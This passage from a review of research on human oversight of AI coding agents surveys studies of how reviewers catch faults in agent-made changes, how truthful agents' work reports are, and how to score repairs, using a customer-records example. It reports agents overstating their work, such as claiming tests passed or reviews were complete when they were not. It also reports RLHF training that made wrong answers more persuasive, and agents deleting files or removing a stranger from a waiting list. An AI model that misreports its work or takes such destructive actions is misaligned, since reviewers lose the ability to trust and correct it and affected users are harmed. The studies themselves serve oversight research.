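Few studies from 2025 and 2026 report how often people find known faults in agent-made diffs. The closest is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants produced evidence that revealed the fault in about half of the attempts with a silent fault. But the participants had worked with the agent and could run the code, so the result isn't a detection rate for reading a diff. METR's maintainers reviewed finished changes, but their verdicts were too inconsistent to serve as an answer key.

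Records of real projects can't fill this gap, as *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) illustrates. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues collected 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects, and ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, on the code before and after each change. Semgrep raised new alerts in 104 of the changes. The published percentages imply new alerts in 51 of the 354 merged changes (14%) and 29 of the 219 closed without merging (13%).

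The near-equal shares suggest that the alerts had little to do with which changes the projects accepted. But they don't show that reviewers overlooked 51 flaws. A Semgrep alert isn't a confirmed vulnerability, and a reviewer may have seen the flagged code and judged it harmless. Projects also rejected changes for other reasons, such as missing tests or because nobody was working on them any more. Calculating a detection rate from this collection would require confirming which alerts are real flaws, searching the remaining changes for flaws that Semgrep missed, and finding out what the reviewers noticed.

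### Rasoi and the difference between confidence and accuracy

An ordinary diff shows changed lines, but an agent may also reorganise a program in ways that are hard to see line by line. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays such changes as a map. Boxes represent parts of the program and outside services, and lines represent the connections between them. After each edit, the map highlights what the agent added, modified or removed. Users can start with the whole system and zoom in on individual components.

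Twelve people who regularly used coding agents worked with Rasoi on their own projects for seven days. The researchers asked them about their experience daily and interviewed them at the end. Several described problems they had noticed. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust, and saw from a removal marked on the map that the agent had deleted a warning sound. Another had asked for a program to be divided into modules, and became suspicious before running the code because the map showed no new parts. The code turned out to be broken.

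In the final survey, ten of the 12 participants agreed that Rasoi had increased their confidence in their own understanding of the program, while only two agreed that it had increased their trust in the agent. Sahni and colleagues see this as the right kind of benefit, because oversight tools should help developers rely on their own evaluation rather than on the agent.

Confidence in an evaluation is useful only if the evaluation is usually right, and the study did not measure how often participants were right. It did not establish how many of the week's changes were faulty, so the problems participants noticed can't be turned into a hit rate, and there is no record of what they missed. The developer who discovered the deleted sound also said that the map had "gained my trust" after a different change, but the study doesn't report whether that change was correct. The study also had no comparison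 group using ordinary diffs, as Sahni and colleagues acknowledge. In the Magentic-UI experiment, a new interface did not help people catch more errors, but it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Rasoi may not have this effect, but its survey results would look much the same if it did.

Another concern is that Rasoi bases its map on the coding agent's own description of the program's structure, which the agent writes after each edit. A validator checks the description before the user sees the map, but if the agent misunderstands how two parts of the program are connected, the map may repeat the mistake.

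Researchers could test Rasoi with the design suggested for VibeTrace, giving reviewers the same agent-made changes with either an ordinary diff alone or the map added. In some of the faulty changes, the agent should have altered parts of the program that it was supposed to leave alone, and in others it should have edited the right place incorrectly. The map seems well suited to exposing the first kind of fault, but could falsely reassure reviewers about the second. In the customer-records case, it would show changes to the matching rule, the merge script and perhaps the tests, all of which the request called for. A developer could correctly conclude that the agent had stayed within its task, feel more confident, and approve a rule that merges Ben Ruiz's record into Ana's.

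## Testing judgement from summaries and explanations

A reviewer who has no time to read the diff or the trace can still read the agent's summary. Its value depends on whether it describes the agent's work truthfully and whether it helps readers judge that work more accurately. A false claim may do no harm if the reviewer checks it, and a summary in which every sentence is true can still lead a reviewer to approve faulty work. Researchers have mostly studied these two questions separately. Studies of truthfulness compare agents' reports with logs and involve no readers. Experiments with readers have mostly used explanations of code or of exam answers, not reports on an agent's run.

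### How true agents' reports are

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used SWE-chat to estimate that a report refers to about one action in eleven. SWE-chat is a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls. For each session, a language model split the agent's final message into claims. If a claim named a file or command, a program searched the log for the first action that involved it. The model tried to match most of the remaining claims to actions.

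The share is low largely because the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. This difference in length also affects a second result. The researchers gave a model only the report, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and compared that list with the log. The average score was 0.20 out of 1, and they concluded that a reader could recover about a fifth of what the agent did. But under their scoring rule, a list of four correct actions would score only 0.13 against a log of 59.

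Neither figure measures how often reports are false. The model also judged 35.3% of the claims to be unsupported by the log, but the researchers draw no conclusion from this figure because the model's judgements differed too much from their own. In a sample of 99 claims, they found support for 36, while the model found support for 66. Some claims were clearly unsupported. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no push.

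When an agent followed its plan, its report resembled the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading or writing, so it can't identify particular false claims. It still gives reviewers a reason to check the trace for any step the agent announced beforehand, such as a backup.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate of false claims, drawn from the same collection, in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. One researcher compared the claims in 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. The 37% is a share of reports, not claims, so its closeness to the 35.3% of claims is a coincidence.

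Yang and colleagues studied the kinds of false claims agents make by examining 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent did merge some changes, pass 225 tests and push the result before reporting "Done", but it pushed to a different branch from the one the pull request used, so the pull request didn't include the requested change. Users had noticed all of these errors, so the sample provides little evidence about the kinds they usually miss.

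An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five tasks that required reviewing every file in a collection. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. It claimed a complete review in 53% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 28%, and disclosed it in 20%. The researchers made the tasks demanding on purpose, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

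The collections also contained planted defects, and the share that agents missed shows why a truthful report is not the same as good work.

| What the agent did and reported | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 77% |

The agents that disclosed the gap did the worst work, but their users at least had a warning.

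### Whether explanations help programmers find errors

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested programmers' judgement directly. An *assertion* is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Programmers use assertions to specify what a function should do. Some researchers have proposed that people review these short statements instead of all the code an AI writes, which would help only if people can tell when an assertion is wrong.

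The researchers took 26 small Python functions and paired each with a correct and an incorrect assertion, both written by a language model. An incorrect assertion raised an error on at least one correct result. The researchers prepared five versions of each assertion, four with a comment and one without. An *exact* comment described the same condition as the assertion, an *over-specified* one described a stricter condition, and an *under-specified* one described a looser condition. An *incorrect* comment was too strict in some respects and too loose in others.

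Each of the 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, judged whether ten assertions were correct, and could assume that the function itself was right. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions (the hit rate) and 26% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. They took 97 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds when they recognised one. Programming experience did not predict accuracy.

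Comments brought no overall benefit. Even exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy over no comment, although people spent about 20 seconds longer when they had a comment. Among poor comments, only the under-specified kind did harm. People judged less accurately with these than with exact comments, and they were more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). The evidence for the lower accuracy is fairly weak (*p* = 0.037, without a correction for multiple comparisons), so the result needs replicating. Accuracy was also lower with under-specified comments (54%) than with no comment (63%), but Kaufman and colleagues mention that difference only as an observation.

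### How a loose comment can hide a fault

One of the functions, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It returns `True` if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. Kaufman and colleagues use it to show how an assertion can look right and be wrong. With its variables renamed, the assertion is:

```python
assert (not result) or any(
    abs(a - b) < threshold
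    for a in numbers
    for b in numbers
    if a != b
)
```

If the result is `True`, the assertion searches for a pair of numbers closer than the threshold. The last condition, `a != b`, is meant to stop it from comparing a number with itself. But the condition compares values rather than positions in the list, so the assertion also skips separate entries that are equal. For the list 2.0, 2.0, 9.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the function correctly returns `True` because the first two numbers are zero apart. The assertion skips that pair, finds only numbers that are 7 apart, and raises an error even though the answer is correct.

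The assertion also passes without checking anything when the result is `False`, because the part before `or` is then true. A broken function that returned `False` for 2.0, 2.1, 9.0 would pass. The researchers treat this as incompleteness, which participants rated separately, so only the first problem makes the assertion incorrect. Of the participants who judged an incorrect assertion for this function, 17.6% recognised it as wrong, while 76.9% of those who judged a correct one accepted it.

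Suppose the assertion came with the comment "If the result is True, two numbers in the list are closer than the threshold." By the researchers' definitions, this comment is under-specified, because it allows the list with two equal numbers and the assertion does not. But the comment describes what the assertion was meant to check, so a reviewer who compares it with the function's description will see that they match and may check no further. An exact comment would have to mention "two numbers with different values", which might make a careful reader pause.

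The summary in the customer-records case, "I removed 212 duplicate customer records," has the same flaw. It matches the employee's request, but the agent's rule for matching records was looser than the request.

In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while each judged five assertions, all with exact comments. They often compared the assertion with the function's description clause by clause. This works well when a requirement is missing, as when one participant noticed that an assertion never checked for whole numbers, but less well when every requirement has a matching clause and one clause is subtly wrong. Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and seven of those were wrong.

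The functions were short, and the comments explained a line of code, not a long series of actions. Kaufman and colleagues had designed the experiment to test comments, so the difference between correct and incorrect assertions was unexpected. Still, a reviewer with an agent's summary must similarly decide whether a plausible sentence matches a piece of work.

### Explanations in other tasks

Explanations may do more for people who can't check the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. About 25 people saw each type of explanation. The acceptance rates in this table are inferred from the paper's accuracy figures.

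| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 60% with either the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments, compared with 54% for the answer alone. People accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, but the drop was about half a dozen judgements. The summary of the reasoning, which most resembles what an agent's user reads, made very little difference.

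The benefit also depends on the task. In Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer and was 49% when they saw an explanation, but only the explanation raised their confidence. In another experiment, with logic questions from a law-school admission test, people who saw a model's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer less than half the time.

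The difference may arise because a reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the wording of a logic question. If so, an agent's summary should help most when the evidence for its claims is nearby, which the citation and specification displays tested with Magentic-UI were meant to provide. In the customer-records case, a reader would find nothing near the word "duplicate" to check it against.

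Readers' own ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers rated error messages rewritten by a language model as more readable than the originals, but it warns that explanations that feel clearer may not help programmers fix errors. Willingness to follow an AI is also a poor measure. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on an AI's predictions more often, including the wrong ones, without making their decisions more accurate.

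### The 2024 experiment on training and persuasion

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, or that a second model predicts they would. If the raters miss errors, the training may reward wrong answers that look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happened under ordinary training. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes per question or ten per program to judge outputs from before and after training. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted more of their wrong outputs. For the story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70%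 with another. For programs, where the reward was passing two simple tests, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later found serious problems in the code for the story questions. The code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model's input didn't include the story, so it could reward an argument for being persuasive but not for being correct. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of a realistic design, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

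Chandna and colleagues reran the training for one of the two reward models, with full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reward model or the programming experiment, and they changed several things at once. So the 2024 experiment is still evidence that some training setups can produce wrong answers that people find more convincing, but its numbers are not a sound basis for estimating what normal training does.

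*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides other evidence on the general concern. In its experiments, RLHF raised satisfaction ratings and also made unverified claims and other misleading language more common. The experiments did not measure how this language affects reviewers.

### Separating the effects of a summary

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that it is still an open question which evidence helps people review AI-written changes. Researchers can study this for summaries by varying the summary independently of the work. Reviewers get no summary, an accurate one, an incomplete one or a false one, and the work is either correct or faulty, which makes eight combinations. All reviewers also get the request, the diff and the trace.

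In the faulty version of the customer-records case, the agent matches on email alone and merges Ben Ruiz into Ana. In the correct version, it merges records only if the email addresses agree and the names differ by at most one letter. This joins Jon and John Park, leaves Ana and Ben apart, and produces 211 merges instead of 212. Suppose all the other merges are right in both versions. The summaries for the faulty version could be:

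| Summary | Text |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Accurate | "I merged 212 records that had the same email address as an older record, whatever the name. I assumed that no two customers share an address. All 14 tests pass." |
| Incomplete | "I updated the matching rule, the merge script and the tests. I merged 212 records and moved their orders to the oldest record. All 14 tests pass." |
| False | "I updated the matching rule, the merge script and the tests. I merged 212 records and moved their orders to the oldest record. I checked that each pair was the same person." |

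The accurate summary of the flawed version includes the wrong assumption but doesn't identify it as wrong, since an agent that had recognised the fault would presumably have fixed it. The accurate summary of the correct version must also include an assumption, such as that people who share an address have clearly different names. Otherwise reviewers could learn to reject any work whose summary includes one.

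The false sentence has to be about the process. It describes a check that the agent didn't make in either version, so it is false in both. A false claim about the result, such as "Each pair was the same person", would be true in the correct version, and the experiment couldn't separate the truth of the summary from the quality of the work.

Researchers should first ask reviewers whether the customer records are now right and how confident they are, and then ask whether the summary is true. A reviewer who notices that the summary reports a check the agent never ran may want to reject the work on principle, even when the records are correct. Without the second question, that rejection would look like a failure to understand the work.

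The next table compares possible results with those of reviewers who had no summary.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| More hits with the accurate summary, no more false alarms | The stated assumption leads reviewers to check whether people share addresses |
| More hits and more false alarms with the accurate summary | Reading about an assumption makes reviewers reject more work in general |
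| Fewer hits and fewer false alarms with every summary | Having any summary makes reviewers more willing to approve |
| Fewer hits with the false summary only | Reviewers believe in the invented check and don't look for it in the trace |
| Fewer hits with both the incomplete and the false summary | Leaving out the matching rule is enough to mislead reviewers |
| Same verdicts, higher confidence | The summary reassures reviewers without informing them |
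| No difference in verdicts or confidence | Reviewers ignore the summary or check everything in it, and reading times may show which |

The fourth and fifth results call for different remedies. If only false claims do harm, software that compares reports with logs could prevent much of it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that found 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample. Of the claims it flagged, 91% were unfaithful, though they warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. If incomplete summaries also do harm, such software would do little to prevent it, because every sentence in those summaries is true. Agents would have to state the rule they applied and what they assumed. The results for under-specified comments make it plausible that incomplete summaries do harm.

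One case isn't enough, because the result could depend on the Ruiz family. With eight tasks, each reviewer can see every task and every combination once, and researchers can vary the pairings across reviewers so that each task appears equally often in all eight combinations. Eighty reviewers would then give 80 verdicts per combination, and a difference of less than about 15 percentage points between two combinations could easily be chance. Reviewers who catch one false summary may distrust the next, so it is safer to recruit more people and give each of them only one type of summary.

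Yang and colleagues propose comparing overstated and faithful reports with over-hedged ones. That would add a fifth type of summary here, which might be the accurate summary with the warning "Some of these merges may be wrong, so please check them all." The warning would fit almost any run. If it increased false alarms as much as hits, it would have made reviewers more suspicious without helping them find Ben.

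## Testing whether people can find and repair faults

In most of the experiments on judgement, reviewers only gave a verdict. At work, somebody then has to fix what went wrong. In a repair study, people can run the code, query the data, change both, and decide when they are finished. The final state shows whether they succeeded, but researchers also have to record the steps people took to learn why a repair failed.

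### Six stages of a repair

The Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues provides the most detailed record of this kind. Each of the 36 participants completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a silent fault in two and had a visible fault in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The code had to pass ready-made checks before they could hand it over, and the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

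The researchers followed the 71 usable attempts with a silent fault through five stages. The table adds a sixth, confirmation, which they did not score separately, and shows what each stage would mean for the customer records.

| Stage | In the customer-records case | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking at all | Doing anything beyond running the 14 tests | 65 of 71 |
| Checking the right thing | Looking at which customers the script merged | 40 |
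| Producing revealing evidence | Listing merged pairs whose first names differ | 35 |
| Recognising the fault | Seeing that Ana and Ben Ruiz are two people | 30 |
| Correcting it | Changing the rule and restoring Ben's record | 26 |
| Confirming the correction | Running the script again to see whether Ben's record survives | Not scored |

Participants repaired two more faults without a targeted test, which makes 28 repairs in all (39%).

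The largest loss by far came between the first two stages. In 23 attempts, people checked something, but only in a general way, such as by rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its code.

One task shows how specific a test may need to be to expose a fault. The function had to add up a gym member's charges, some approved, some refunded and some cancelled. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and testing a cancelled charge might not either, though it is a reasonable test to try. A test with an approved charge of 40 and a refund of 40 would expose the fault, because the total should be zero and the code returns 40. A participant could also find the fault by reading the code.

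Silently reading code leaves little trace in the logs, so this method can miss it. The researchers also had to infer what people were trying to do from their messages and test inputs. A second coder worked through about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of that portion. Asking participants during the task what they are testing would make their aims easier to classify, but it would prompt them to think about what they are testing. It is probably better to ask at the end, with a screen recording to help them remember.

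People corrected 26 of the 30 faults they recognised, but those were probably the easier faults, and the people who recognised them were probably the better programmers. The table therefore doesn't show that repair is easy once somebody knows about the fault. To find out how well people who missed a fault could have repaired it, researchers would have to tell them about it.

### Difficulty, confidence and time

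Success depended heavily on the task. Participants repaired the refund fault in 9 of 12 attempts (75%), but they repaired the fault in a gym scheduling function in only 1 of 12 (8%). That function was meant to combine overlapping classes in the same room, but the agent had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it also combined classes that ran back to back. Only a test in which one class starts at the exact minute another ends would reveal the fault. Pilot sessions had not revealed how much the tasks differed, and Dissanayake and colleagues caution that their overall rate is specific to the six faults they chose.

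Participants' confidence hardly varied. In 34 of the 43 attempts that left the fault in place (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.08 for the gym classes, which almost everyone got wrong, and 4.50 for the refunds. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 participants who repaired one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they repaired.

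Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into making the correction, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped. Almost nobody solved the gym-class task, although it took longer than the refund task (8.7 minutes against 6.1). People also spent a larger share of successful attempts not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

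Beginners repaired 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Practice and recent failures

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, then started a second round with three new tasks. They repaired silent faults in 10 of 36 attempts (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds, but understood the results better in the second. In the first round, they produced revealing evidence 15 times and missed its meaning four times; in the second, they produced it 20 times and missed its meaning once.

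The gains in recognition and repair were statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the task, but the increases in relevant checks and revealing evidence were not. One participant said that learning about a failed task "made me think that there might be a trap", so the second round measured people who had, in effect, been warned. People at work seldom learn their results so quickly, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide for them. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

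Task order may also matter. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits theories of complacency, but the 11 attempts came from only six people, and the two groups mostly faced different tasks. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty (*p* = 0.020), but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

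Another reason for caution is that participants had the same order of conditions in both rounds, so by the second round all of them had already encountered a visible fault. Overall, they repaired roughly four in ten silent faults whether the visible fault came earlier or later in the round. A better test would vary the number of correct tasks between the two faults, from none to perhaps ten, and use the same silent faults in each version.

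### When somebody else does the later work

These participants repaired code they had requested minutes before. In practice, a colleague who first sees the code months later may have to repair it. Two experiments on later work are often mentioned in this context, and both are easy to misread as evidence about repair by people.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which developers first added a feature to a Java website for finding recipes, some with AI assistants and some without. Then 75 other developers, mostly professionals, each extended the search in one of the finished solutions to cover cost, without using AI. They took a median of 136 minutes on code written with AI and 173 minutes on code written without it. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.56), and the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for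 code written with AI.

Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people for this phase but had 75, enough to reliably detect only a large effect. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates. The tools date from late 2024, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. The most important limitation for studying repair is that the researchers passed on only solutions that met the acceptance tests. Like the extension task of Balepur and colleagues, the experiment therefore didn't test whether people can find a fault.

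In the other experiment, agents did the later work. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the contents of functions from open-source projects and had an agent write them again. They kept the new versions that passed the tests for the original behaviour. An agent then tried to do a later task, such as fixing a reported bug, starting from either the human code or the agent's code.

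The second agent did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13 percentage points. In the other four, it did equally well or better. The ICML 2026 abstract, under the title *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, calls the effect consistent, which is slightly stronger than these results support. When the second agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, it was the human code 64% of the time.

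Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the gap. The clearest predictors were subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. The tests for the first task had not caught these differences, and in that respect they resemble silent faults. A person who took over the code might also have trouble with them, or might notice them sooner than an agent would. Patel and colleagues did not compare people with agents because they would have had to recruit many developers.

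Results may also depend on which agent wrote the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents in real projects and reports that the agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and later maintenance.

A direct test of later repair would give the same faulty run to the people who requested it and to newcomers. Newcomers wouldn't remember the original request, but they may be less likely to assume that the agent understood it.

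### Effects that no edit can undo

Code is usually the easiest part of the work to restore, because programs such as Git keep earlier versions. Other effects can be permanent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented failures of AI agents into 12 overlapping types. It labels 42 of the failures "no effective repair", meaning that the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or obtain a meaningful remedy.

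In 22 of the 42 cases, a person was involved at every step, and what needed repair was usually a statement. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The answer disappeared after a complaint but came back three days later. In the other 20 cases, the agent acted more independently. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire section of the user's drive, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent, while trying out a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

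These counts cover only publicly reported cases, so they don't show how often agents cause permanent harm. The cases do show that an undo button isn't enough by itself, because whether anyone can reverse an action depends on what the action left intact, such as a backup, a deleted-items folder or an unchanged queue.

Researchers therefore need to know before a test which repairs are possible. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) examined whether 129 errors that AI agents had made in simulated phone companies, banks and personal apps could be fixed. They fixed 57, proved from the software that 15 could not be fixed, and left the other 57 as unknown. They also went through 30 runs step by step. In nine, they could identify exactly when repair became impossible, and each time it was at the faulty action itself. In 14 others, the error was still fixable at the end of the run. If a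 case has no complete fix, a participant who recognises this and tells the people affected should get full credit.

#### What counts as restored

It can be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They note that two screens can look identical while a hidden settings file differs, so they count an earlier state as restored only if the screen matches and the same further actions lead to the same outcome as before. For the customer records, this would mean looking at Ben's record, then logging in as him, placing an order and seeing whose name appears on the parcel.

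Their test needs one change here. The repaired database should be compared with the database as it would be now if the agent had done the task properly. The database from before the agent's run is the wrong target, because customers have placed orders since then and most of the merges were correct.

Asking people to rate repairs is a weaker method. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) had people compare 1,130 pairs of written plans for recovering from harm an agent had caused. The researchers had derived eight qualities of a good plan from an earlier round of comments: thoroughness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, prevention of a recurrence, avoidance of new harm, communication, and respect for the user's choices. Two people rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was barely above chance (kappa of 0.15).

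Raters also tended to prefer quick, narrowly targeted plans, even when they were less thorough. A plan that only restored Ben's record would fit that preference, but it would leave the faulty rule in place, along with any other wrong merges nobody has complained about. The eight qualities are a useful reminder of what to look for, but a repair score should rest on facts that researchers can check.

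### Finding an error and leaving the fix to an agent

People who find an error don't have to correct it themselves. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) recorded how one scientist and a team of AI agents mapped nanoparticle films with an X-ray beam in three sessions that took more than 50 hours. Afterwards, a language model went through all the messages and traced who had introduced, noticed and fixed each error.

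In the three sessions, 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections were for errors that an agent had introduced and the scientist noticed. Yet the scientist made only one fix, to the software connecting the agents to the instrument. In a typical case, the scientist saw on a live map that the measurements were 0.05 mm apart, although the agents were supposed to be able to space them as closely as 0.01 mm. The agent in charge had correctly confirmed that the setting was right, but the program did not use it. Another agent then corrected the program.

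The scientist compared the results with what was physically plausible while the agents searched the code, which seems a sensible division of labour. But the study doesn't show whether the scientist could have made the fixes alone. It also can't show what share of errors were caught, because the logs include only errors that somebody eventually noticed. The findings come from one person at one instrument. A human annotator who checked samples of the model's reconstructions confirmed between 62% and 86% of them.

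If people leave repairs to agents, the outcome depends on how well the agents repair errors and on what people tell them. Dokme and colleagues measured this by having 12 models continue from the same errors with four levels of help: no hint, a notice that an earlier action had been wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan. On average, the models corrected about 2% of the errors at each of the first three levels and 11% with a plan. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with a plan. A complete recovery required correcting the error, finishing the original task without new damage and, where there was a user, telling them about the error.

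These rates look worse than they should, because they include errors nobody could have fixed. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, and GPT-6.1-sol, unlike most of the others, benefited from learning where the error was. Still, the results suggest that a manager who tells an agent only "Ben Ruiz's account has disappeared" may be leaving out what it needs most, a description of everything that needs fixing. To write that description, the manager has to reconstruct accurately what the first agent did.

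Somebody also has to check the agent's repair. In one of the three simulated environments, 40 of the 84 runs that completed their task left the original error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. In another, agents with a plan corrected an error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them. A study of repair can let participants use an agent if they would have one at work. It should then record whether they checked the agent's fix and score the final state the same way for everyone.

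### A repair score for the customer records

Researchers can turn the customer-records case into a test of repair by letting time pass after the faulty run. Suppose Ben has since placed another order, which the system filed under Ana's name, and one of his earlier orders has gone to Ana's city. Thirty other customers have also placed orders. The researchers have planted a second wrong merge, in which the script joined Paul Stern's record to his wife Mia's, and nobody has complained about it. The mail system has sent all of these customers a notice about the merge.

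Reviewers work in a copy of the company's systems, with access to last night's backup. They can earn six points.

| Part | One point each for |
|---|---|
| Code | A rule that keeps Ana and Ben Ruiz, and Mia and Paul Stern, apart |
| | A rule that still joins Jon and John Park |
| Data | Ben's record, with his postal address and all his orders, including the latest |
| | The same for Paul |
| People | A replacement or refund for Ben's lost parcel |
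| | A message to all four customers that corrects the notice about the merge |

The researchers list new damage separately. It includes any order or record that the repair deletes or changes by mistake, and any of the 210 correct merges that it reverses, since the employee had asked for those. Giving points for avoiding damage would give a high score to someone who did nothing, and subtracting points for causing it would let a reviewer who lost 30 orders make up the points elsewhere.

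Before scoring, the researchers rerun the merge script, as the company would the next time it cleans up its records, to see whether the repair lasts. The table gives the results for five invented reviewers.

| What the reviewer did | Code | Data | People | New damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverted the diff | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Restored the whole database from the backup | 1 | 0 | 0 | All orders since the backup lost |
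| Restored Ben's record and orders, and sent him a new parcel | 1 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Corrected the rule and restored both customers | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Did the same, replaced the parcel and wrote to the customers | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

The third reviewer would have earned a point for data if the researchers had scored the work immediately, but the faulty rule was still there, and the next run merged Ben into Ana again. The next run also undid the second reviewer's repair, which had brought back both men. Both reviewers still get a point for code, because the agent's rule joins Jon and John Park.

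Only the fifth reviewer made a full repair, with six points and no new damage. A study's repair rate should count only full repairs, but the separate columns are worth reporting because points lost in different columns need different remedies. Reviewers who lose points for data may need better tools for restoring single records. The fourth reviewer may not have thought of the customers, or may have assumed that another department would write to them. If another department does write to customers, the researchers should give the points for passing on an accurate list of the people affected.

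Someone on the research team has to do the full repair before the study begins, to prove that six points are possible and to see how long it takes.

Researchers could also test people with the four levels of help that Dokme and colleagues gave to agents, randomly assigning reviewers to get no hint, Ben's complaint, the faulty line of code, or a written repair plan. If full repairs rise sharply with the complaint alone, the main difficulty is noticing that something is wrong. If they rise only with the plan, people can find the fault but don't know how far its effects reach. Random assignment would avoid the selection problem among the 30 attempts in which Dissanayake's participants recognised the fault unaided.

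Some reviewers should instead get a correct run with no complaint. Dissanayake and colleagues included 72 attempts with correct code, but they do not report how often participants broke it. In the customer-records case, a suspicious reviewer might restore the old rule and separate Jon Park from John Park again. The researchers would record that as new damage, even if the reviewer thought the change had helped.

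## Keeping reviewers' attention realistic

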